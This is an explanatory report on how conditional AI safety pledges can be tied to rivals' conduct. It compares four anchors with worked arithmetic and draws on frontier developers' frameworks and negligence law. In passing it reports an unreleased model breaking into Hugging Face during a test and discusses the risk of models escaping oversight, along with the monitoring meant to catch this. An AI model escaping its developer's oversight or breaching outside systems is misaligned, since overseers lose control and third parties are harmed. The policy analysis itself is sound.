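# What a conditional AI safety pledge should be tied to: the least careful rival, the industry median, the most careful firm or a fixed floor

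## How a safety pledge can depend on what rivals do

A reciprocal AI safety pledge is an AI company's public commitment to keep certain protections in place, on terms that depend on what its competitors do. A company may promise to hold back a dangerous model as long as its competitors hold back theirs. It may also reserve the right to relax a protection once a competitor has released a similar model without that protection.

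The companies that make such pledges are frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers put their pledges in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, monitoring, delay, or protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run the model).

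Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, covers twelve companies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts thirteen developers because it includes Shanghai AI Lab. Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and applies stronger safeguards when a model has it. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is a model's ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them set their own thresholds.

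In an ordinary clause of this kind, a developer commits to do Y if its model can do X, whatever happens elsewhere in the industry. A reciprocal pledge adds a condition about other developers. Williams and colleagues found some comparison with competitors, explicit or implicit, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks they examined: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The count includes borderline cases. Amazon, for example, compares its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include a rival's model.

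### Why a firm would look at its rivals

Safeguards take money, staff and time that a competitor without them can use for other work. In late November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company also set itself a 14-day wait after training each new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety work, with more than 100 to follow.

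The benefit of a safeguard spreads much more widely than its cost. Suppose each of five firms can adopt a safeguard that costs it 3 units of profit and reduces a shared danger by enough to be worth 1 unit to each of the five. A firm that acts alone pays 3 and gets back 1, so it loses 2. If all five act, each pays 3 and gets back 5, so each gains 2. Every firm is better off if all five act than if none do, yet each does better by leaving the work to the others. A conditional promise is one way out of this collective action problem, because a firm that says "I will if you will" does not risk being the only one to pay. The promise works only if the other firms reciprocate and each firm can tell that the others have.

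In the arithmetic above, a firm that acts alone wastes its own money but still does the others some good. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that lone restraint could instead leave the world less safe. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the least protected developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. That conclusion depends on two further premises, that the careful firm would lose its place at the frontier if it paused, and that its presence there does enough good to outweigh the risk it adds. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

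Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the collective action problem is real and conclude from it that Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved in that direction. Diario TI reports that he now considers self-regulation insufficient because a single non-compliant company could endanger the public. On that view, a reciprocal pledge is a stopgap, useful until a law binds every developer.

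Developers usually express the comparison with rivals through the idea of marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, measured against a stated baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline world

The risk that a new model appears to add depends on the baseline it is compared with. Williams and colleagues list several candidates, including human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Some companies use fixed baselines. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's novice threshold uses the tools available in 2021. If the baseline is a competitor's model, it changes as competitors release new models. The more dangerous the models already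 on the market are, the less risk a new model appears to add, even though it is just as dangerous as before. A firm using this baseline can conclude that its safeguards have lost their value because a competitor dropped its own.

### The parts of a reciprocal pledge

Two pledges can both promise to "match the industry" and differ in almost every other way. It helps to compare them on the five parts that matter.

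What a pledge tied to rivals requires depends partly on which rivals count. The pledge may refer to every company with a published framework, to a list of named firms, or only to those with a model as capable as the firm's own. Anthropic's current policy defines the group differently for different commitments. Its promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures covers only those that have or will soon have a "highly capable" model, a category the company reserves for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Its promise to make a significant effort to match a better safeguard covers any competitor that has one, provided that Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at comparable or lower cost. A firm can therefore change what its pledge requires without rewording it, by deciding that some company is or is not a relevant rival.

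The trigger is the event or finding about rivals that brings the clause into force. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a very narrow one. As Williams and colleagues recount, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with government. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the trigger to any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk. The trigger in OpenAI's 2025 competitor clause is about as broad, but the company must first "rigorously confirm" the facts.

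The anchor is the reference point that sets the level of safety a firm must meet once the trigger has occurred. The four designs compared here differ in which anchor they use.

Pledges also differ in which direction rivals' conduct can move a firm's safety level. A one-sided rule only lets the level rise towards the anchor, while a two-sided rule also lets it fall to the anchor. Williams and Freund describe a change of direction at Anthropic in February 2026. Under the old policy, the company started from a high level of future safeguards and could come down if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts lower and goes up if others adopt them or if it has a clear lead. If every firm knew exactly what the others were doing, the two policies might lead to similar safety levels. They differ when the facts are unclear, because a firm that cannot establish whether the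 trigger has occurred stays at its starting level. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to determine whether one of its scenarios applies.

Someone also has to decide that the trigger has occurred, and frameworks are vaguest about this step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of published policies, found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" even for steps as large as pausing development, and that it is not clear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Anthropic is more specific than most. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve its risk reports. When a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.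 This makes approval harder, but all of these decision-makers belong to the company whose interests are at stake. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

### Four anchors and five firms

The definitions are easiest to state if each firm has a single number, its safety level, that represents the strength of its safeguards. A higher number means stronger safeguards. The four anchors are as follows.

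- The least-careful anchor requires no more than the lowest safety level among the relevant rivals, or that level plus a stated margin.
- The median anchor requires the safety level of the middle firm when the members of a named group stand in order. For a group with an even number of members, the examples here take the midpoint between the two middle firms.
- The leader anchor requires the highest safety level in the group.
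- The fixed floor is a minimum safety level that the firm holds whatever its rivals do.

Writers on AI policy use "floor" in two senses. It can mean the lowest level found anywhere in the industry, which drops whenever the least careful firm gets worse. It can also mean a minimum that stays where it is, as when Amodei argues that a federal law should be a floor on which individual states can build. In this report, "fixed floor" always has the second meaning, and "the lowest level in the industry" refers to the first.

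Suppose five firms, A to E, have safety levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The least-careful anchor without a margin is 2 (firm A's level), the median anchor is 5 (firm C's) and the leader anchor is 9 (firm E's). The fixed floor could be any number, but this example uses 5. The table shows what happens to each firm if all five adopt the same design. For the three rival-based anchors, "may fall" applies only under a two-sided rule; under a one-sided rule, those firms stay at their current levels. In the last column, "may fall" means that the pledge does not stop the firm from falling to that level.

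| Firm | Level now | Least-careful anchor (2) | Median anchor (5) | Leader anchor (9) | Fixed floor (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | no change | must rise by 3 | must rise by 7 | must rise by 3 |
| B | 4 | may fall by 2 | must rise by 1 | must rise by 5 | must rise by 1 |
| C | 5 | may fall by 3 | no change | must rise by 4 | no change |
| D | 6 | may fall by 4 | may fall by 1 | must rise by 3 | may fall by 1 |
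| E | 9 | may fall by 7 | may fall by 4 | no change | may fall by 4 |

The columns for the median anchor and the fixed floor are deliberately identical. Both designs require the same thing on the day the firms sign, and their requirements can differ only when some firm's level changes. A later section covers how the levels then move.

For simplicity, the example counts all five firms, including the one making the pledge, so each anchor has the same value for every firm. Real clauses tend to refer to "another" developer, which would make the least-careful anchor 4 for firm A, whose weakest rival is B, and the leader anchor 6 for firm E, whose most careful rival is D. The anchors also depend on which firms are counted. If the firms decide that A is too far behind the frontier to count, the least-careful anchor rises from 2 to 4 and the median from 5 to 5.5, even though no firm has changed its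 safeguards. If they leave out E instead, the leader anchor drops from 9 to 6.

A single overall score also hides differences between areas of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives AI companies one overall grade each, based on six domains that include risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five of the six domains. Even with a clear overall leader, then, a pledge to match the most careful firm would point to a different company in the remaining domain. The problem is worse lower down the ranking. Two firms could both be at level 5, one with excellent protection of its model weights and poor misuse filters, the other with the reverse, and a rival that set out to match "level 5" would learn very little about what to build.

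A safety level also doesn't measure risk. A firm at 6 with a very capable model may pose more danger than a firm at 4 with a mediocre one, and a weakness in a model with many users exposes more people to accidents than the same weakness in a model with few. The levels have no units, so going from 2 to 4 may not cost the same or add the same protection as going from 4 to 6. They are useful mainly for tracing how a rule passes changes from one firm to another.

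### Two tests

The comparison applies two tests to every design. The first is resistance to a downward ratchet, in which each weakening of standards permits another and nothing restores the earlier level. Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode. A single defector might cause many firms to lower their safeguards at once, or small reductions, each defensible alone, might add up unnoticed. A design does well on this test if a decline at one firm does not spread to others.

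The other test is the burden on the firm that adopts the pledge, in money, staff, delay and lost ground. This matters outside the firm too, because a pledge that is too burdensome tends not to survive. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It then withdrew that commitment on the ground that pausing alone would make it fall behind. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. They also report Anthropic's explanation that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards. A burdensome pledge can therefore distort what a firm is willing to find out about its own models.

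The tests tend to conflict because both depend on how far a firm may lower its safeguards when its rivals do. Suppose a rival drops by one level. If the pledge lets the firm follow, the firm saves the cost of that level, but two companies are now a level lower. If the pledge holds the firm in place, the weakening stops with the rival, but the firm keeps paying for a safeguard when its competitor has just become cheaper or faster. The tests do not always conflict. A fixed floor set at 2 would add no costs for any of the five firms today, and no rival's decline could shift it. But it would also let firm E fall from 9 to 2, so the level at which a pledge holds matters as much as whether it holds.

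## The case for matching the least careful rival

A firm that ties its pledge to its least careful rival can cut its safeguards when that rival does. This saves the firm money, and defenders of the idea think it harms the public very little, because the rival's model has already created most of the danger. Several companies have reserved a right to move towards the standard of the least careful firm in the industry, under conditions that differ a good deal, but companies have not promised to match it.

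### The clauses

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of danger.

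The clause applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
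- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival lab had already released a similar one. The clause in OpenAI's framework is narrower, because it also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI still do better than the rival. But the clause could well bring a release forward. Under the framework, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and a lower requirement is easier to meet.

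OpenAI also considers rivals' conduct in its ordinary safety reviews. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, the group must weigh the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The framework does not apply the four conditions to this step. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a release without the specific announcement that the clause requires, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. In both cases, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the full board can reverse.

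Anthropic changed the clause's reasoning as well as its trigger. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" so that AI could help stop a reckless actor. The October 2024 version, which Williams and colleagues found still in place in May 2025, relied on a comparison of risks. Once a less protected rival had triggered the clause, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" (the protections that a threshold calls for) because its own addition to the risk would be small. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The clause did not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's or to consult government before lowering them. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026.

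Other developers have similar provisions in different forms. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but kept a provision that lets it adjust a model's security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security. Meta's 2025 framework counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that once one company has released a model that makes the scenario possible, no equally capable model released later can be critical. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft compares its models with tools already available, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

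OpenAI may not keep its clause in its present form. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems under development. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate the company's new model, Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The company has meanwhile tightened its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes new requirements for evidence that a model behaves as intended, and confirms that the company is holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it meets OpenAI's safety standards. It remains unclear whether the rewritten framework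 will let OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones.

### The argument

The reasoning behind these clauses has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival has a model about as capable as the firm's own, with weaker safeguards, and that model now largely determines how much risk the world faces.
2. As long as this is so, the firm's own safeguards remove only a small part of the total risk.
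3. Safeguards cost money and time, so a firm that keeps them loses ground to developers who take less care.
4. The firm should therefore lower its safeguards and use what it saves for something that does more good.

The companies supply the first two premises. OpenAI writes that a rival's unprotected system could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it, and Anthropic gave the small size of its own contribution as its reason. Williams and colleagues read the frameworks in October 2025 and found that none explicitly stated the third premise, though they thought companies might well have it in mind. Anthropic has since argued openly that a developer that holds back alone may lose its place at the frontier.

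The argument is strongest when the risk is misuse and anyone can download the rival's model. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A second company has an equally capable model behind strict filters. An attacker blocked by those filters can download the first model and get the same help. The filters still cost the second company money and may block honest biologists, so the company could reasonably ask whether the staff who work on them would prevent more harm by doing something else, such as screening orders for dangerous genetic material.

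A similar argument applies to protecting a model's weights from theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a comparable one is free to download. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company consider comparable open models when deciding how well to secure its weights. They found it less clear whether a company may do so for its other safeguards.

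Google DeepMind makes the related argument that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them, just as locking one door to a room does little good if a second door is unlocked. This explains why the case for matching the least careful rival appeals to people who care about safety. They can believe that safeguards matter a great deal and still conclude that one company's safeguards matter little on their own.

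Safeguards can take up computing power that a firm could otherwise use to compete. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks every token, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed. At that rate, a firm with fixed computing power could do only about 83 per cent of the work it could otherwise do (100 ÷ 120), a serious handicap against a rival that does no such monitoring.

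The example fits the argument poorly, though, because monitoring is there to catch a company's own model if it starts to act outside its limits. A rival's failure to monitor its models does not make OpenAI's any less likely to do so. The third premise can therefore be true of a safeguard to which the second does not apply, and a firm short of money has a reason to obscure the difference.

Lowering safeguards also has disadvantages for a firm. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and staff, and that a firm with strong safeguards is better prepared for future regulation and better protected if something goes wrong. They also think courts might be hard on a company that recognised a risk, installed a safeguard and then weakened it to match a competitor, since the company could no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable.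 They do not estimate the size of these effects, so their points weaken the third premise but do not refute it.

This reasoning is rare in other industries. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. A common principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to perform at least as well as the existing state of the art, so new systems are compared with good practice. The nearest parallel Williams and colleagues find is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus adds relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and someone other than the laboratory can refuse permission.

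### Whether total risk stays the same

The second premise is the one that matters most, and whether it holds depends on how the dangers of different models combine. There are two simple possibilities:

- **Worst model only:** total risk = the highest risk from any single model
- **Sum of all models:** total risk = the risks from all models added together

Suppose the rival's model carries a risk of 10, in arbitrary units, and the firm's own carries 1. If only the worst model counts, the total is 10 and stays at 10 when the firm drops its safeguards and its own risk rises to 10. In that case the defenders are right, and the firm's safeguards did not reduce the total risk. If the risks add up, the total rises from 11 to 20. Real dangers fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on the type of harm.

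#### Misuse

The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose which model to use. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for total misuse risk to stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable. They do not claim the list is complete.

Attackers must know about the rival's model and what it can do. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, since information about dangerous capabilities may not be public and attackers may simply use the model they have heard of. Attackers must also be able to switch easily, which Williams and colleagues also find questionable. They think switching is probably easy in most cases, but someone who moves from a commercial service to a downloadable model may need more computing power and technical skill.

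An example shows how much these two conditions matter. Suppose 100 would-be attackers currently use the careful firm's model, where safeguards hold the success rate to 1 in 100, compared with 10 in 100 on the rival's model. If all 100 know about the rival's model and can switch to it, 10 succeed whatever the careful firm does. If 30 stay with the careful firm, the expected number of successes is 0.3 among them and 7 among the 70 who switch, for a total of 7.3. If the firm then matches its rival, the total rises to 10, so its safeguards were preventing 2.7 successful attacks even though most of the attackers could get around them.

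OpenAI's duty to acknowledge a change publicly keeps the company honest, but it could also help attackers. If OpenAI announced that it had relaxed its safeguards because a rival's dangerous model lacked them, attackers would learn where to look. OpenAI could limit the problem by leaving out details, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the claim.

The remaining condition is that two unprotected models together are no more useful to an attacker than one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. One model might be good at designing an attack but poor at writing the code for it, and another might have the opposite strengths. This weakens the second premise, and it also means that if an attack needs both models, the careful firm's safeguards become more valuable when the rival drops its own, because they are then the only obstacle.

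#### Accidents

Accidents are harms caused by a model behaving in ways nobody intended, such as giving bad medical advice or worsening a user's mental illness. People have accidents with whichever model they happen to use and don't seek out the least protected one, so the total number of accidents depends on how many people use each model.

Suppose a rival has 100 million users and causes 2 harms a year per million users, while the careful firm has 300 million users and causes 1 per million. The table shows the total yearly harms if the careful firm keeps its safeguards, matches the rival, or keeps its safeguards but loses 100 million users to the rival as a result.

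| What the careful firm does | Harms at the rival | Harms at the careful firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Matches the rival | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Keeps its safeguards, loses 100 million users | 400 | 200 | 600 |

Matching raises the total by 60 per cent, even though the careful firm ends up no worse than a company already on the market. The increase is this large because the careful firm has more users. If the user numbers were swapped, matching would raise the total only from 700 to 800.

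The last row covers the best reply from defenders of matching, that safeguards drive users to the less careful company. Each million users who leave add one harm a year, so the total would reach 800 only if all 300 million left. If fewer leave, the firm does less harm by keeping its safeguards. The calculation leaves out what a firm might do with its influence if it kept its market share, and someone who thinks that influence is very valuable could still prefer to match.

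#### Loss of control

Williams and colleagues think the argument is weakest for loss of control, meaning a model that escapes its developer's oversight and acts on its own. If one model carries a 1 per cent chance of such an event, they note, a second model like it could double the chance. With two independent risks of 1 per cent, the exact figure is slightly lower:

chance of at least one event = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99 per cent

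If the second firm's safeguards kept its risk at 0.1 per cent, the total risk would be about 1.1 per cent, and matching the rival nearly doubles that total. With thirteen developers, each at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one event is about 12 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption. If two models share a flaw and would fail in the same circumstances, the combined risk is closer to 1 per cent, which helps the defenders a little. But the combined risk could also be greater than the sum of the separate risks. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, and so be harder to control than any one alone.

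These differences affect the two clauses unequally. OpenAI's clause covers only severe harm, so most of the accidents in the table fall outside it, and the objection about numbers of users is weaker against it than against matching in general. The loss-of-control objection applies directly, because AI self-improvement is one of the three areas the clause covers. OpenAI applies the same four conditions to all three. If it took the second condition seriously, it could sometimes relax its filters against weapons misuse but hardly ever its protections against a model that escapes.

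### How standards could erode

Safety standards could decline across the industry even if a firm could measure its rivals' models and safeguards accurately, which is hard, and even if each decision to match did little harm by itself. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden and a gradual version of this decline.

In the sudden version, each of the five firms, A to E, has a clause that lets it lower its safeguards when another developer has weaker ones. Firm A's decision to drop its safeguards triggers the other four clauses at once, so the least responsible company ends up setting the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues consider this possible, given how intense the competition is, unless a government or regulator can step in. A defender might answer that the threat of being matched would deter A from dropping its safeguards, but that works only if A expects to lose by being matched.

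In the gradual version no one defects, and the number of developers matters a great deal. Suppose thirteen developers each decide that an increase of 2 per cent in today's total risk is too small to count. If all thirteen act on this, total risk rises by 26 per cent, or by about 29 per cent if each measures its 2 per cent against the total after the previous firm's increase. Every firm has stayed within its limit, and all thirteen can start again from the new baseline.

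The clauses do little to prevent this. Anthropic's referred to a "small" increase and OpenAI's refers to one that is not "meaningful", but neither company quantified its term. Each company assesses only the effect of its own change. A limit on the combined effect of every company's changes would close the gap, but someone would have to track the total, and no single developer can do that.

Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several frontier developers, also warned in June 2025 that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". The Forum suggested that common industry practices might help, but what those should contain was still unclear when Williams and colleagues wrote four months later.

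Marginal-risk reasoning also gives firms very little reason to restore safeguards they have dropped. Suppose all five firms have dropped their safeguards against weapons misuse, and attackers can move freely between the models. If one firm restores its safeguards, attackers use the other four models, and total risk does not change. Each firm can truthfully claim that restoring its own safeguards would make no difference, even though total risk would fall enormously if all five did so.

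Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has spent a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other mines. Courts in some jurisdictions reject that defence and hold every operator liable. The comparison is a good one because it shows the flaw in how the argument counts harm. Each firm counts only the difference it makes while the others carry on as they are, so when several firms reason this way at once, none of them counts the harm they cause together.

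### What OpenAI's margin prevents

OpenAI says it will stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and this promise does prevent one kind of race. Suppose OpenAI and a competitor both have this clause, and the competitor drops to level 2. OpenAI may come down to just above 2, but the competitor cannot cite that reduction as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI is still the more careful of the two. If the clause didn't require this margin, two firms that each slightly underestimated the other's safeguards could push each other down step by step. The margin makes this less likely, though a firm that badly underestimated its rival's safeguards could still end up below it by mistake.

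The margin does not prevent a large drop. The framework requires OpenAI to be "more protective" than the other developer but does not specify by how much. If a firm at level 9 had this clause and its rival were at level 2, the firm could give up nearly all of its lead by dropping to 2.1 and still satisfy the requirement. If the rival then dropped to level 1, the firm could follow it again. A fixed margin of, say, three levels would leave the firm at 5 after the first drop, but the firm could still follow the rival down each time it dropped further.

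Staying more protective than a rival also does not keep total risk down when the risk grows with use. In the accident example, the careful firm could let its rate rise from 1 harm per million users to 1.9 and remain better than the rival's 2, but total harms would rise from 500 to 770. The same arithmetic applies to any severe harm that becomes more likely as more people use a model. OpenAI's second condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should rule out a change of this size. The clause therefore relies mainly on that condition to limit total risk, and the condition depends on OpenAI's own assessment of a quantity that nobody knows how to measure well.

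The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements when a competitor has weaker safeguards, but it does not require the company to raise them again once the competitor has fixed the problem. A time limit would be a simple remedy. The reduction could expire after, say, six months unless OpenAI confirmed that the competitor's safeguards were still weaker.

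## The case for matching the industry median or common practice

A pledge tied to the industry median would depend on what several firms do, whereas one tied to the least careful rival lets a single company set the standard for all the others. No frontier developer appears to have made a median-based pledge. Williams and colleagues reproduce the rival-based clauses that six developers had published by October 2025, and none of them mentions a median, an average or a typical firm. The closest wording comes from Google DeepMind, which argues that some safeguards are worth much less unless the whole field adopts them.

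### Google DeepMind's condition on the field

The February version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended such safeguards for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them "may depend on" whether all relevant organisations adopted similar protocols. This condition mattered most for the security of model weights. For a model able to automate AI research fully, Google DeepMind recommended level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. It added that the whole field had to adopt this level, and that security this strict might substantially hinder innovation. In a blog post on the same day, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem and urged developers to work towards common standards.

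Google DeepMind's February wording sets a condition on the whole field, which differs from a median. Suppose the recommended level is 5 and the five firms from the earlier example stand at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The median is 5, so a median pledge would require level 5 of every firm that signed it. Google DeepMind's condition would fail because firms A and B, at 2 and 4, do not give similar protection. It would still fail if B rose to 5 and A stayed at 2. Because one holdout breaks a condition about "all relevant organizations", the February wording is closer to the least-careful anchor than to the median. Google DeepMind did not specify how many holdouts would release it from its own protocols.

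Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 drops that warning but keeps the argument behind it, so the company still has the same reason to wait for others. It also contains a test that comes closer to common practice. If Google DeepMind has not reached the recommended security level for a dangerous model, it may still judge the model's security adequate, for example because that security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. The framework doesn't specify which of those models count, so the test could support the least-careful, the median or the leader anchor. Suppose Google DeepMind is firm C and its four rivals all have comparable models, with security at levels 2, 4, 6 and 9. It would need level 2 to match at least one rival, level 5 to match the median and level 9 to match them all.

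Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps both the argument and the test. It also raises the recommended security to "Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. In late September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the newest.

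These passages may soon matter in practice, because Google says it cannot rule out that its new model, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google recommends Level 2+ for both. It also decides for itself which other models are similar and whether its security matches theirs. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

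### Why a firm might choose the middle

One reckless firm cannot pull the median down to its own level. If A abandons its safeguards and falls from 2 to 0, the median stays at 5. A careful firm has more influence because it starts above the middle. If E falls from 9 to 0, the order becomes 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and the median drops to 4, which is the lowest that any single firm's weakening can take it. Under the least-careful anchor, either firm's fall would lower the standard to 0. Several firms have to weaken before the median falls a long way, and a later section calculates how many.

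Extremes at the top don't affect the median either. E could rise from 9 to 20 without changing what a median pledge requires of the other firms, so they can plan their costs without worrying about what the most ambitious company will do next.

At least half the group always meets a median standard already, so a firm below it has good evidence that the safeguards exist and that a company can run them and stay in business. The required improvement is also fairly small, at 4 levels in total (3 for A and 1 for B), compared with 19 for the whole group under the leader anchor. The evidence that a company can stay in business is weaker for small firms, though. Google DeepMind builds its protections on Google's existing security infrastructure, while a start-up would have to buy or build its own, and the expense could ruin it even if the safeguard is routine for larger firms.

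A company can also explain a median pledge easily. An executive who wants to spend more on safeguards has to persuade investors that competitors will not profit from it, and "most of our competitors already do this" is probably the simplest argument available. A company below the median has to explain why it omits a precaution that most of its rivals can afford, a kind of explanation that courts have long heard.

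### Custom and reasonable care

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. To decide what was reasonable, a court often looks at custom, or what others in the same trade normally do. When most of the trade takes a precaution, an injured person can use this to show that the precaution was practicable and well known. A defendant can argue that an ordinary careful business would also have left out a precaution that almost no one takes.

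Custom is only evidence, however, and the classic American authority for this is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two barges sank in a storm, and the owners of the cargo sued. The tugs towing the barges had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed the forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Only one shipping line routinely fitted its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had done what nearly everyone did. According to Casebriefs' *The T. J. Hooper*, the trial court found the tugs and barges unseaworthy and held them all liable to the cargo owners, and the appeals court agreed.

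Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care and common care are the same in most cases. But he reasoned that custom could not settle the matter, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. If custom were the test, the members of a trade could excuse any omission by all making it. Hand concluded that courts must have the last word, and that some precautions are so important that omitting them is a fault even if everyone does it. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and a storm warning was plainly worth the price.

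Later courts have kept using this reasoning. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a page of cases that cite the decision, includes a 1999 Ohio case about a train derailment and a 2000 federal case about temperature instructions for cargo. A narrower version of the exception, in a decision excerpted by vLex, lets courts override an industry's custom only when later technology has made the custom negligent. Even this version could easily apply to AI, where new safeguards appear all the time and most companies could be well behind the best available.

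Hand later offered a formula for reasonable care, in a 1947 case about another barge. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss and L is its size. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected saving is $50 million (0.005 × $10 billion), so the company is negligent without the safeguard, even if none of its rivals has one. If the safeguard lowers the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving is $10 million and the company may reasonably do without it.

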